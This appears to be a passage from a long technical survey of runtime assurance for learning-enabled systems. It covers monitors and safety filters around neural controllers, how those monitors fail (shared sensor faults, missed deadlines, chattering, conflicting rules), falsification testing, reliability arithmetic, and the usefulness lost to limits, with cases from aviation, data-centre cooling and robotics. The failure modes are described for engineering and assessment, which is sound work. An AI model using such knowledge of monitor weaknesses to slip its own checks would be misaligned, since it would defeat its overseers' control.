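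*Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, Amundson and colleagues at Collins Aerospace, 2020) applies the first edition of the standard to a neural network that helps an aircraft taxi. The network uses a camera image to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centre line and at what angle it is pointing, and a conventional controller steers from those two numbers. The researchers surrounded the network with several kinds of monitor and used formal methods to generate critical components. In their demonstration, the architecture kept the aircraft safe even though the network had defects.

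A taxiing aircraft can brake to a stop, but deciding when to brake is harder. A monitor for a vehicle approaching a wall can measure distance and speed itself, whereas a taxiing aircraft relies on the network to estimate its position. If the monitor used the same estimate, it would approve wrong commands caused by errors in that estimate. The monitor therefore needs independent evidence of position, but if that evidence is good enough to steer by, the network may be unnecessary.

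Later work on the same task tried to verify the network directly. In *Verification of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2022) trained a second network to produce a plausible camera image for any position and heading. They joined the two networks into a system with only a few inputs instead of thousands of pixels, and proved that it would keep the aircraft on the runway. The proof covers only images the second network can produce, so it may not cover an unusual shadow or a patch of snow.

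### Searching for collisions with five possible commands

A short list of actions can simplify verification, as it does for ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. An early version could issue only five advisories, which were no action or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. It looked up each advisory in a table of about two gigabytes. To save memory, researchers trained 45 small neural networks to approximate the table, and the networks became standard test cases for verification tools.

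Most early proofs covered single decisions, for example that a network would not advise a left turn in a certain region. Such proofs do not show whether the aircraft will collide after a series of decisions, which Bak and Tran (2022) examined in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe*.

Bak and Tran worked backwards from collisions. The two aircraft move according to simple equations between decisions, so a computer can calculate which earlier states would lead to a collision under each advisory. It then has to check whether the network would give that advisory in those states. Bak and Tran made this check finite by rounding the network's inputs to a grid, so that every state in a cell receives the same advisory. The computer runs the network once for each cell and discards the cell if the network gives a different advisory. If it can trace a path back to a plausible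 starting state, it has found a possible collision.

Rounding might create a collision that the original networks would avoid, so Bak and Tran refined the grid whenever the proof failed, until they found cases in which the original networks, without rounding, also let the aircraft collide. They assumed perfect sensors, instant compliance with advisories and an intruder that flew in a straight line. These assumptions made collisions easier to avoid, so the failures are hard to attribute to the test conditions. The result applies to a research prototype, not to the tables or the finished system.

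A continuous steering command would have given every cell a range of possible next motions. Limiting the networks to five advisories made a nearly exhaustive search practical, but it did not make the networks safe. A designer would still need to add a monitor that checks each advisory against the other aircraft's position, or correct the network and search again.

### Where the regulators stand

A company with a convincing runtime assurance design still has to persuade an aviation authority to approve it. When ASTM completed the revised standard in 2021, it noted that there was no accepted formal guidance for certifying commercial unmanned aircraft with complex functions.

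The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) sets out principles for future work, but not a certification procedure. It favours starting with low-risk uses and distinguishes *learned* AI, whose parameters are fixed before use, from *learning* AI, which keeps changing in operation. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published more detailed guidance. Its 2024 concept paper covers machine learning that assists people or works with them, and leaves more autonomous systems for later. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on its first proposed regulatory material on the trustworthiness of AI in aviation.

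Both authorities have looked to industry for a technical standard. A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, two bodies that write aviation standards, has been working on one, named ARP6983 and ED-324, which was still a draft at the end of 2025. It covers how developers should collect data, train a model and verify the result, so it bases assurance on the model's development, which runtime assurance tries to avoid relying on. The planned first edition covers only models that developers train beforehand and then freeze. That excludes the machine-learning autopilot in ASTM's example, which learns during flight, although runtime assurance can in principle accommodate it.

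## Testing the safety mechanism and recognising its failures

Runtime assurance relies on proving that the mechanism around the learned controller is safe, rather than the controller itself, so an assessor has to check that the mechanism works. Hobbs and colleagues ask "who checks the checker?" and point out that a second monitor to check the first would need a third. The usual solution is to keep the mechanism simple enough to verify directly, one component at a time.

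Engineers write down each component's assumptions and guarantees. For the vehicle approaching the wall, the distance sensor might guarantee readings accurate to within 20 centimetres, the monitor a decision every tenth of a second, and the brakes a deceleration of at least 5 m/s². Each component's guarantee is an assumption in the proof for the next, and together the guarantees imply that the vehicle stops in time. If the proof is correct and the vehicle still hits the wall, at least one of these statements was false. Much of the assessor's work is therefore to create conditions that might make one of them false.

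### Errors in the monitor's own program

A monitor may enforce the wrong rule, or its program may not follow the rule. Scott, Perez and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)*, use *validation* for checking that the rule is right and *verification* for checking that the program follows it. They work on Copilot, a language in which NASA engineers write monitors for experimental drones and rovers. An automatic translator turns each monitor into a C program and may introduce errors.

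The tool CopilotVerifier proves for each monitor that the C program and the original rule give the same outputs for the same inputs. As in the proof for the braking vehicle, the program and the rule start in matching states, and every step keeps them matching. The tool also proves either that the program cannot crash or that it crashes only where the original rule would.

While developing it, the researchers found several bugs in the translator, including memory errors. In one case, a function that returns the sign of a number gave 0 for an input of zero in the original rule but 1 in the C program. A monitor that used this function to tell which way a vehicle was moving would have treated a parked vehicle as moving. Copilot's developers have since fixed these bugs.

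Such a proof cannot show that the rule itself is right. One of the paper's examples is a thermostat that averages five temperature readings to smooth out noise and signals "heat off" when the average exceeds 21 degrees. If the average starts at 19.5 and every new reading is 25, the average does not pass 21 until the third step, because each reading counts only from the step after it arrives. CopilotVerifier would rightly approve this program, because the delay is part of the rule. The delay is harmless in a thermostat, but a vehicle moving at 10 metres per second with ten steps a second would travel two metres in that time.

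### When the plant differs from its model

The braking formula assumes that full braking slows the vehicle at a rate of exactly b. To allow for slopes, wind and worn brakes, engineers add a disturbance w to the model, so that the speed changes at a rate of u + w. They assume that w stays between −W and W. A set is *robustly invariant* under a control law if a plant that starts inside the set stays inside it however w varies within those bounds.

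In the worst case, the disturbance cancels part of the braking throughout the stop, so the safe set shrinks to

d ≥ v²/(2(b − W)).

For a vehicle moving at 10 metres per second with a braking limit of 5 m/s², the formula gives these distances, which ignore the decision period:

| Bound on the disturbance, W (m/s²) | Distance required (m) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 12.5 |
| 2 | 16.7 |
| 4 | 50 |

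If W is 5, no distance is enough. A 10% downhill slope alone accounts for about 1 m/s², so a bound of 1 leaves no margin for wet tyres. A bound of 4 covers almost any road but excludes most of the states in which the vehicle would be useful.

When there are several disturbances, a safety filter must choose a command that satisfies its barrier condition for all of them at once. Hobbs and colleagues show that if the disturbances enter the equations linearly and each has a fixed range, it is enough to check every combination of their minimum and maximum values. The number of combinations doubles with each added disturbance, from four for two disturbances to 1,024 for ten.

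To test the bound on braking error, engineers can measure full braking with a heavy load, worn tyres and a wet slope. If the model assumes a deceleration of 5 m/s² with an error of at most 1 m/s², a single stop at less than 4 m/s² disproves the bound. In operation, a safety margin that shrinks while the backup is in control is a sign that the model is wrong. Under full braking, the margin d − v²/(2b) should stay constant. If the brakes deliver 4 m/s² instead of 5 m/s², the margin shrinks by two metres per second when the vehicle is moving at 10 m/s.

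A monitor can also check continually that the plant behaves as modelled, by comparing each measurement with a prediction based on the commands it has sent. Suppose the vehicle starts to brake fully from a reading of 10 m/s, W is 1, and each speed reading may be wrong by 0.1 m/s. After half a second, the model predicts 7.5 m/s, with a total permitted error of 0.7 m/s either way, so the reading should be no higher than 8.2 m/s. If the brakes deliver only 3 m/s², the reading will be at least 8.3 m/s, which shows that the model no longer holds. After a tenth of a second, the monitor could not have distinguished the fault from noise. The vehicle travels more than 4.5 metres in the half second before the fault is certain.

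It is better to detect the problem before an emergency. The research agenda *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes that each learned component state the conditions it relies on, such as sensor quality and maximum delay. When a condition fails, the component should report "unknown" instead of a guess, and the monitor could then slow the vehicle while there is still room. Some changes would remain hidden, though. Gentle braking works much the same on wet and dry roads, so it does not reveal that full braking has become weaker. The designer needs either another source of information, such as a rain sensor, or a bound that always allows for wet roads.

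A disturbance larger than the bound may still push the plant out of the safe set. The assessor should test this case, because the filter may then find no command that satisfies its conditions. Hobbs and colleagues suggest switching to a backup that steers the plant back into the set.

### When one sensor misleads both controllers

Suppose the learned controller and the monitor share a distance sensor that reads five metres too long. When the monitor starts braking at a reading of 12 metres, the vehicle is only seven metres from the wall. It needs 10 metres to stop from 10 metres per second, so it hits the wall at about 5.5 metres per second (12 mph). The monitor's records look normal until the impact.

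ASTM's input manager must compare independent measurements, which exposes some of these faults. But comparing a distance reading with the speed measured at the wheels does not reveal a constant error of five metres in the distance, because the reading still falls at the right rate. Detecting that error requires an independent measurement of distance.

Engineers can test for such errors by *fault injection*, deliberately introducing a fault and observing the result. *Formal Analysis of a Fault-Tolerant Extension of the ROSACE Flight Controller* (2026) describes how to do this in simulation. A software block between the true quantity and the sensor's output distorts the reading, for example by making it drift downwards. The method applies the same fault patterns to a controller with single sensors and to one with three copies, then checks the recorded flights against the safety requirements.

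Using the middle reading from three identical sensors protects against one bad reading, but not against two sensors that fail in the same way. For example, three identical cameras may all fail in fog. The assessor should therefore include faults that affect every sensor in the tests, and the designer may need a sensor that works on a different physical principle.

*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) builds on Perception Simplex, a design for cars that backs up a neural network's obstacle detection with a classical algorithm. The algorithm uses lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, and is proven to detect any obstacle above a minimum height that increases with distance. The car must therefore travel slowly enough to stop within the distance at which detection is guaranteed. For example, if the proof covers knee-high obstacles only within 20 metres,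 a vehicle that can accelerate and brake at 5 m/s² and decides ten times a second may travel at no more than about 13 metres per second (29 mph). The proof also assumes that the lidar works properly, which must be checked separately.

### Late decisions and violations between samples

If the monitor misses one decision, the learned controller may accelerate for another tenth of a second. For the vehicle moving at 10 metres per second, with acceleration and braking both limited to 5 m/s², this increases the distance needed to stop from 12.05 to 14.2 metres. The monitor may miss a decision because a calculation takes too long, another program occupies the processor, or the sensor data is old. An assessor can recognise the fault from interventions that begin after the plant has crossed the boundary.

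A monitor's average computing time is a poor guide to its longest. The monitor that Jäger and colleagues built for a delivery robot took almost 150 times as long in the worst case as on average. To test the timing, engineers can load the processor fully, present the most complicated scene the machine might encounter, and delay the monitor on purpose. Even then, the longest time they measure may not be the longest possible.

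One remedy is a "heartbeat", a signal that a component sends at regular intervals. If the monitor's heartbeat stops, a separate timer can start the backup. This works only if the backup can run without the monitor.

Even a punctual monitor can miss a violation between two readings. Every recorded state is then safe, but there is a scrape on the wall. Actuator limits make it possible to calculate how large the violation can be. If a vehicle's acceleration never exceeds a in either direction and the readings are T seconds apart, it can come at most

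aT²/8

closer to the wall than the closer of two successive readings. With a limit of 5 m/s² and ten readings a second, this is about six millimetres. With one reading a second, it is about 62 centimetres. The designer can add this distance to the safety margin or take readings more often, and an assessor can check the result by recording the vehicle's position much faster than the monitor does.

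### Faults that may not break a safety rule

A test that checks only for violations will miss *chattering*, in which control switches back and forth many times a second. If the distance reading fluctuates by 20 centimetres either way, a vehicle near the boundary may seem to cross it at every step. Engineers will then see the recorded commands alternating or hear the actuators rattle. They can provoke the fault by holding the plant at the boundary with a controller that always pushes outwards.

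Using separate thresholds for taking control and returning it prevents this chattering if the thresholds are further apart than the full 40-centimetre swing of the reading. Another remedy is to make the backup keep control for a minimum time before returning it. This delay must apply only to returning control, because the backup has to be able to take over at once.

A plant can also be safe but stuck. Suppose a blended filter gives equal weight to a request to accelerate forwards at 5 m/s² and a backup command to accelerate backwards at the same rate. The commands cancel, so a stationary vehicle does not move. A switch can cause the same problem if the learned controller repeats its rejected command whenever it regains control. A safety proof will not reveal this problem because a vehicle that stands still does not violate the safety rules.

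The assessor therefore needs a separate requirement for progress, such as getting at least a metre closer to the destination every 30 seconds. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) notes that engineers of real-time systems routinely use watchdog programs to detect *livelock*, in which a system keeps acting without making progress. A watchdog might request a different route or call a person. The requirement must allow for detours that temporarily take the vehicle further from its destination.

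Bansal and colleagues try to avoid unnecessary stops by telling the learned controller which constraint its command would break and letting it try again. If the second command is also unsafe, the safety layer substitutes its own command. The proof of safety still holds, but the second attempt must finish in time and isn't guaranteed to be better than the first.

Two safety rules may also conflict, as they did in the tank with the larger valve. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft that is about to both hit the ground and cross a geofence. If each rule has its own recovery manoeuvre, the system may cross the geofence while avoiding the ground. Such a conflict can appear as an optimisation problem with no solution or as two recovery manoeuvres that interrupt each other. Engineers can look for conflicts by starting simulations where the boundaries of the two safe sets meet.

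The best remedy is to calculate one manoeuvre that satisfies both rules. The Automatic Integrated Collision Avoidance System does this for collisions with the ground and with other aircraft. Hobbs and colleagues report that the integrated approach performs better but costs much more and takes longer to develop. Designers can instead keep the recoveries separate and deal with the most critical danger first. If no manoeuvre can satisfy both rules, the designer has to decide in advance which rule the aircraft may break.

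### Injecting faults and searching for crashes

Jäger and colleagues tested their delivery robot in three stages. They first simulated the equations from their proof, then used a more detailed simulator that included effects the equations left out, and finally ran the physical robot. The first stage can reveal mistakes in the switching logic, but only the later two can show that the equations are inadequate.

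Faults can also come from the part of the system that chooses the task. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) injects faulty commands that skip a checkpoint, enter a restricted area or make the mission impossible to complete later. A monitor that checks only braking distance would miss all of these faults as long as the car had room to stop. Each fault has a type, a trigger, a duration, a severity and an expected hazard. The faults begin near places where the vehicle must make a decision, to test whether the monitor detects them while the vehicle can still recover. The evaluation also covers how often the monitor rejects valid commands and when the fallback cannot help.

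Another method, *falsification*, searches automatically for a simulated run that breaks a requirement. The search program scores each run by how well it met the requirement, with a negative score for a violation, and uses the scores to choose further runs. In the driving example of *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2018), a large negative score represents a high-speed collision and a score near zero a glancing one. The paper also stresses the importance of separating avoidable collisions from those another road user made unavoidable.

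Researchers often test these search programs on a simplified simulation of an F-16 ground-collision avoidance system. *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) compares several programs. Two of them had results for this model, and they tied for the highest falsification rate in the comparison. *Part-X* (2021) describes a program that also estimates the proportion of possible cases that lead to a violation. Its developers ran each search 50 times. For an altitude setting of 2,350 feet, the estimated range included zero, so the result was inconclusive.

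These failures do not show that the real Auto GCAS is unsafe, because the simulated system is much simpler. A simulated crash is also weak evidence against a mechanism if the aircraft started too low or in too steep a dive for any mechanism to save it. An assessor should ask which starting states the designer claims are safe and search among those. One crash from such a state disproves the claim. If the search finds no crashes, that supports the claim without proving it, because the program may have missed a small unsafe region.

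It also helps to know how hard a failure was to find. *Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models* (2023) omits test problems where random search finds a failure within 75 simulations more than half the time. Failures found this easily are especially worrying to an assessor, because ordinary use may soon produce them too.

### The reliability calculation

The figures in this calculation are illustrative and do not describe any particular machine. Suppose the learned controller needs rescuing once in 100 hours, and the safety mechanism fails once in 100,000 rescues. If the failures are independent, the rate of unprevented failures is

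1/100 × 1/100,000 = 1/10,000,000 per hour.

One failure in ten million hours is very good for many machines, but it is a hundred times more frequent than the FAA's guideline for catastrophic failures, which is one in a billion hours. To meet the guideline, engineers could make the safety mechanism a hundred times more reliable, or improve the learned controller until it needs the mechanism only once in 10,000 hours.

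The learned controller's quality therefore still matters. Retraining does not invalidate a proof that holds for every command, but it can change the reliability estimate. If a retrained controller needs ten rescues an hour, the same mechanism will fail about once in 10,000 hours. Engineers should measure the rescue rate again after each update.

A failure rate of one in 100,000 is also hard to demonstrate by testing. To be 95% confident that the rate is that low, engineers would need about 300,000 independent rescues without a failure, roughly 180 times as many as the Auto GCAS flight tests produced. At one rescue per 100 hours, that many would take 30 million hours of ordinary operation. Engineers can create dangerous situations more quickly in simulation, but the result is only as reliable as the simulator.

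The multiplication is valid only if the mechanism is no more likely to fail when the learned controller issues a dangerous command than at any other time. Suppose that once in a million hours, a single sensor fault makes the learned controller issue a dangerous command and also prevents the monitor from detecting it. This adds ten times as many failures as the original calculation predicted, bringing the total to about one in 900,000 hours. Making the backup more reliable would barely improve this figure.

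Bansal and colleagues model how faults spread through a car's software. In their model, a fault in a monitored function affects later functions only if the safety layer also fails, while a fault in an unmonitored function can reach them directly. They classify two functions as independent if neither depends on the other's output, and give lane detection and obstacle detection as an example. But both may use the same sensor, so a dirty lens could make them fail together. An assessor who wants to multiply their failure rates also has to check whether the functions share sensors, a power supply or a processor.

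The calculation also omits accidents that the mechanism causes by intervening when it should not, as MCAS did. If the mechanism wrongly applies full brakes once every 1,000 hours, and one in 10,000 of these stops causes a serious crash, this adds another failure every ten million hours, doubling the original rate.

A safety mechanism has to prevent more harm than it causes. Hobbs and colleagues warn that runtime assurance adds cost, complexity and parts that can fail, requires more evidence for certification, and gives attackers more to target. They advise against it if engineers can test or verify the main controller adequately by ordinary means. They also say runtime assurance may be an unnecessary complication if neither safety nor the mission depends on the controlled system.

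## Measuring how much usefulness the limits cost

A safety mechanism can pass every test and still leave the machine barely useful. The most direct way to measure the loss of usefulness is to compare how well the machine does its job with and without the mechanism, for example in parcels delivered per hour. Engineers often can't risk running the real machine unprotected, so they make the comparison in simulation, or compare the protected AI controller with the older controller it replaced.

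Other measures are easier to collect. The *intervention rate* is the share of steps at which the mechanism alters the learned controller's command. The average size of the corrections distinguishes a slight easing of the throttle from an emergency stop. Engineers can also measure the size of the safe set, ideally as a share of the viability kernel. For example, the ellipse computed earlier for a cart covers about 75% of its kernel. But this figure counts all states equally, and a delivery robot loses nothing if the mechanism excludes states it would never visit.

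The intervention rate means little without a measure of task performance. A low rate may mean that the controller has learned to do its job safely, or that it is so cautious that it never approaches a limit. A vehicle that stays parked, for example, has a rate of zero. A high rate is not necessarily a bad sign, because a controller that constantly pushes against a limit may be getting the most out of the machine.

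### A vehicle that sees 12 metres ahead

Suppose a vehicle's sensor sees 12 metres ahead and its monitor decides every tenth of a second. An obstacle may be standing just out of view, so the vehicle must always be able to stop within 12 metres. If it holds a speed v until the next decision and then brakes at a rate b, its highest safe speed is the solution of

0.1v + v²/(2b) = 12.

A vehicle that can brake at 5 m/s² can travel at up to about 10.5 m/s (23 mph), and one that can brake at 2.5 m/s² can travel at up to about 7.5 m/s (17 mph). These speeds come from the braking formula, not from measurements or a published source. Halving the braking limit lowers the vehicle's top speed by 28%, so a journey at top speed takes about 40% longer.

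The designer could recover that speed with a better sensor, since a vehicle with the weaker brake can travel at 10.5 metres per second if it sees about 23 metres ahead. The loss also depends on the job. A vehicle that rarely exceeds 5 metres per second because its route is full of pedestrians would lose very little usefulness with the weaker brake.

### Masking, replacing and projecting

How much usefulness a learned controller loses also depends on what the mechanism does with an unsafe action. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) compared three methods. *Masking* lets the agent choose only from safe actions, as a preemptive shield does. *Replacement* substitutes another safe action for an unsafe one, chosen at random in the main comparison. *Projection* substitutes the closest safe action, as a safety filter does.

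The researchers tested all three methods on a simulated pendulum and a simulated quadrotor that had to hover at a fixed point. The methods used the same safe set, so any difference between them came from how they changed the actions. The researchers trained agents with five learning algorithms, repeated each run with ten random seeds, and trained unprotected agents for comparison. For replacement and projection, they counted the share of steps at which the method altered the action. Masking leaves no altered actions to count, so they measured the range of actions the agent could choose from, relative to the range available when the plant is at rest.

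No protected agent broke a safety rule, while unprotected agents still broke some after training had settled. On the quadrotor, replacement earned the highest average reward of the three methods and intervened much less than projection. Subtracting a small penalty from the reward at each intervention improved both replacement and projection, and both then earned more than the average unprotected agent.

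Surprisingly, a random safe action works better than the closest one. Krasowski and colleagues point out that the closest safe action usually lies on the edge of the permitted set, which tends to leave fewer safe actions at the next step. After several unsafe requests in a row, the agent may have almost no choice left. Small numerical errors also sometimes left the projection problem without a solution. So making the smallest correction at each step does not necessarily preserve the most usefulness over a whole run.

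Both tasks were fairly easy tests of the safety mechanisms because they rewarded the agent for staying near a resting point well inside the safe set, so the safe behaviour was mostly also the best. Rewarding a vehicle for driving faster would be a harder test. Krasowski and colleagues warn that an overcautious check could leave an agent with only trivial actions, such as standing at the roadside forever.

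### Training with and without runtime assurance

An agent that trains under runtime assurance may come to depend on it, because it never experiences the consequences of its own mistakes. To find out how often this happens, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, trained 880 agents on a simulated pendulum and on simulated spacecraft docking in two or three dimensions. The docking speed limit fell as the spacecraft approached its target, from about 0.4 metres per second at 100 metres to 0.24 at 20 metres.

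The experiments used two common learning algorithms, PPO and SAC. PPO learns from the actions its current policy takes, while SAC can also learn from older experience and puts more emphasis on exploration. The table gives average results for two-dimensional docking with a Simplex switch active in every test. Each run lasted at most 1,000 steps.

| Training | Runs that docked | Steps per run | Interventions per run | Average correction |
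|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no switch, no penalty | 60% | 451 | 269 | 0.85 |
| PPO, no switch, penalty for violations | 67% | 763 | 1.0 | 0.05 |
| PPO, switch, no penalty | 85% | 349 | 242 | 0.94 |
| PPO, switch, penalty for interventions | 88% | 710 | 1.1 | 0.06 |
| PPO, switch, trained on corrected actions | 0% | 371 | 371 | 12.8 |
| SAC, no switch, penalty for violations | 0.3% | 999 | 11 | 0.26 |

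The SAC agents in the last row are timid. The switch intervened at only about 1% of their steps, but they almost never docked. The PPO agents that trained with the switch but without a penalty docked in 85% of runs, although the switch intervened at 69% of their steps. They also took about half as many steps as the agents penalised for interventions, presumably because the penalised agents kept well below the speed limit. An operator who cares about time might prefer the unpenalised agents, even with far more interventions.

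To test for dependence, the researchers turned the switch off. The unpenalised PPO agents still docked in 83% of runs, but they broke a safety rule at about two-thirds of their steps. The researchers also tested a switch that simulated its backup manoeuvre instead of using a precomputed safe set. Turning that switch off cut the success rate of unpenalised agents from 92% to 34% and that of penalised agents from 73% to 46%. In three dimensions, however, penalised agents docked in 89% of runs with that switch and 92% without it. Hamilton and colleagues conclude that agents sometimes become dependent on the switch, that this is partly a matter of chance, and that a penalty makes it less likely.

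An agent that depends on the mechanism is still safe while it keeps running, but the mechanism must intervene more often, which raises the failure rate calculated in the previous section.

The agents in the fifth row never docked. During training, the researchers recorded the switch's corrected action instead of the agent's own, so these agents never learned that their requests were bad. Phan and colleagues' pendulum networks probably failed for the same reason. The average correction of 12.8 is far larger than the thrusters' range of −1 to 1, which suggests the agents were requesting impossible amounts of thrust.

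Training without runtime assurance but with a penalty for violations was consistently among the best methods across the experiments. If the agent also has to be safe while it trains, Hamilton and colleagues recommend runtime assurance with a penalty for interventions.

### Whether limits help an agent learn

In the first shield experiments, agents with a shield learned faster. Krasowski and colleagues found that protected agents learned at least as fast as unprotected ones, but noted that an unprotected agent may sometimes learn more about how the plant behaves because it can try unsafe actions.

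In the Air Force study, the benefit depended on the algorithm. PPO agents generally needed less training with runtime assurance. In two-dimensional docking, SAC agents that trained with the switch but without a penalty did not improve. Hamilton and colleagues think this is because SAC relies on exploring, and the switch kept the agents from trying actions near the boundary. Agents that trained with safety filters had some early successes, but those that trained with a switch reached high scores sooner. A switch does nothing until the last moment, so it leaves more room to explore. As in the quadrotor experiment, the method that made the smallest corrections was not the best one for training.

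Hamilton and colleagues also tried to replicate published comparisons and found that some studies had given the protected agents easier starting positions or had tuned only the new method's settings. Others had made the unprotected agents learn to recover from crashes that would have ended a real run. When the team corrected for these differences, almost all of the claimed improvements disappeared.

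*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that an agent can train with a filter checking every action and still reach the best policy that satisfies the safety constraints. The paper disputes the common view that enforcing hard constraints during training must lower the best performance an agent can eventually reach. An unsafe policy might still earn more reward, and a filter that also blocks harmless actions might exclude the best safe policy.

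*Learning When to Act* (2026) reports an experiment in which runtime assurance improved performance. Its agents choose both a command and how long to wait before the next one, and longer waits reduce communication. Without runtime assurance, the average wait was shorter on all three simulated plants, dropping from 0.308 to 0.167 seconds for a cart balancing a pole. By one measure, the deviation from the target also roughly doubled for the cart and tripled for a quadrotor. But the experiment also removed the penalty for interventions, so it can't show how much the override itself contributed.

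The same work shows why good performance under runtime assurance may be a poor measure of the agent. When the researchers fixed the waiting time for the pendulum, the mechanism overrode the agent at 80.6% of steps, and the result was much like that of a standard linear controller.

### Cooling data centres and large buildings

The best industrial evidence comes from data centre cooling. In 2016, DeepMind and Google built an AI system that recommended cooling settings for Google's data centres, and staff decided whether to apply them. This cut cooling energy by around 40%, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018). Staff found that applying the recommendations took too much effort, so the companies let the system control the equipment directly.

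*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the limits on the new version. Every five minutes, the system discards any action whose effects it can't predict with confidence and checks the rest against constraints set by the operators. The data centre's own control system then checks the chosen action again, and the operators can take back control at any time. The companies deliberately restricted the system to a narrower operating range and acknowledged that this gave up some energy savings, but they did not quantify the loss. The improvement over historical performance was 12% at launch and about 30% nine months later. The drop from 40% to 30% does not measure the savings lost to the limits, because the two figures do not come from a controlled comparison.

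The system still made useful discoveries within the limits. One operator told Gamble and Gao he was amazed that it used winter weather to produce colder water than normal, which reduced the energy needed for cooling.

Luo, Paduraru and colleagues made a proper comparison in a later paper, *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They tested a learned controller at a university's cooling plant and in a commercial building with shops, flats and a clinic. At each site, they alternated daily between the learned controller and the existing rule-based one for three months. They compared hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand, and ignored the first two hours after each switch. The learned controller used about 9% less energy at the university and 13% less in the commercial building.

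The learned controller operated under 59 constraints on its actions and 24 on measurements such as temperatures and flow rates. One rule, for example, stopped it from turning a chiller on and off more than once every two hours. The building managers had never had to write down their rules so precisely, and the first versions were sometimes too strict. At some steps the constraints conflicted and left no permitted action. At others, they blocked actions that the learned controller would have chosen, even though the old controller took those same actions. The researchers and managers then relaxed the constraints. Luo and colleagues could not measure how much this helped, because the trials were too short to test each change separately.

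The savings were smaller in hot weather and at high demand. Luo and colleagues suggest the equipment was then running near full capacity, which left the controller fewer choices. If so, the constraints were probably not the main obstacle to larger savings.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes these trials as two field experiments rather than a broad, lasting deployment. It does not count Google's data-centre system as a confirmed case of reinforcement learning, because the system may have used a different control method. The savings there still show what a neural-network controller can achieve within limits, however it was trained.

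Limits can also restrict what a controller learns about the plant. *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* describes a 2018 experiment in which Lazic, Lu and colleagues let a program randomly vary the fans and water valves in a large data centre for three hours. They kept each setting within a safe range and limited how much it could change every 30 seconds. They built one controller's model from this data and another's from a week of ordinary operation, which provided 56 times as much data. Each controller ran for about a day. When temperature and pressure were close to their targets, the controller based on random exploration cost about 7% less in fan power and water.

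The week of ordinary data was less useful because the old controllers had kept the plant in such a narrow range that the data barely showed how it would respond outside that range. Data from a learned controller with equally narrow limits would have the same gap. Lazic and colleagues suggest starting with a cautious range if there is no historical data, then widening it gradually.

### Robots that share a workspace with people

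Robot arms that work beside people are usually slower than fenced ones, because a faster arm hits harder. In 2016, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published limits on contact force for different parts of the body in its specification TS 15066, which it incorporated into its main standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, in 2025. For both the chest and the hand, the limit is 140 newtons if the robot presses a person against something and 280 newtons for a brief impact. The specification models an impact as two masses with a spring between them, which gives a highest safe speed of

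F/√(μk),

where F is the force limit, k is the stiffness of the body part, and μ is the product of the two masses divided by their sum.

Halving the force limit therefore halves the speed. For an arm with an effective mass of 12 kg, the specification's values give a speed limit of about 0.58 metres per second for contact with the chest and 1.35 for the hand. So if the workspace lets the arm reach only people's hands, the arm can move more than twice as fast.

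A limit that depends on whether anyone is nearby reduces usefulness much less. Suppose the arm moves parts one metre and could travel at 2 metres per second with nobody nearby. If it always keeps to the chest limit, each move takes about 1.7 seconds. If sensors reliably detect people in time and the arm slows down only for the 10% of moves when someone is close, the average move takes about 0.6 seconds. These calculated times ignore acceleration and braking.

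### Separating real danger from cautious mathematics

The limits reduce performance partly by blocking dangerous actions and partly by blocking harmless ones that the analysis wrongly rules out. Better analysis can recover only the performance lost by blocking harmless actions.

Suppose the vehicle with a 12-metre sensor range has a motor that can take it to 15 m/s. If its brakes deliver 5 m/s², it can't safely exceed 10.5 m/s, and better analysis can't raise that limit. Suppose also that nobody has measured the brakes in the wet, so the monitor is set for only 2.5 m/s² of braking and holds the vehicle to 7.5 m/s. If tests show that the brakes always deliver at least 4 m/s², the monitor can safely allow 9.4 m/s. If tests show that wet brakes deliver only 2.5 m/s², the lower speed is necessary on wet days, but a rain sensor could let the vehicle go faster on dry ones.

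In Krasowski and colleagues' terms, the actions that the mechanism can verify as safe are a subset of the truly safe actions, and designers should try to make the two sets match. If the plant is small enough for a grid calculation, they can measure the gap by computing the viability kernel. For larger plants, they have to look for harmless actions that the mechanism blocks.

The cooling trials suggest checking the records of a trusted older controller for actions that the new constraints would forbid. This can reveal a rule that is too strict, but it will miss harmless actions that the older controller never tried. The engineers also need to check why the old action was harmless, because a setting that worked on many mild days may still overload the equipment on a hot one.

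Uncertain predictions also make a controller cautious. Luo and colleagues' controller adds a margin to a predicted measurement before comparing it with the limit, and the margin is larger when the prediction is less certain. Suppose the water must stay below 7 degrees, and the controller predicts 6.5 degrees for a certain action. It rejects the action if the margin is 0.8 degrees but allows it if the margin is 0.3. As more data makes the predictions more certain, the controller can use more of the plant's range without anyone relaxing the limit.

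## Judging whether a task suits bounded actions, from machines to general-purpose AI

Bounded actions suit some tasks much better than others. Before anyone designs a monitor, an assessor can ask six questions about the task:

1. Does the designer know every route by which the AI can affect the world? A limit on a valve achieves little if the controller can also rewrite the valve's firmware or email the operator.
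2. Can sensors measure the part of the state that matters?
3. Does the model's error have a known bound? Without one, nobody can say how large the safety margin should be.
4. Can the designer write the harm as a rule about states? "The water must stay below 7 degrees" is such a rule, but "nobody should feel cheated" is not.
5. Can the system reach a safe condition in time from any state the limits allow?
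6. Is the task still worth doing inside the limits?

If the answer to the last question is no, the system will be safe but pointless. A "no" to any of the others leaves a gap in the safety proof, which the designer can sometimes close by changing the task.

### A cooling plant and a robot arm

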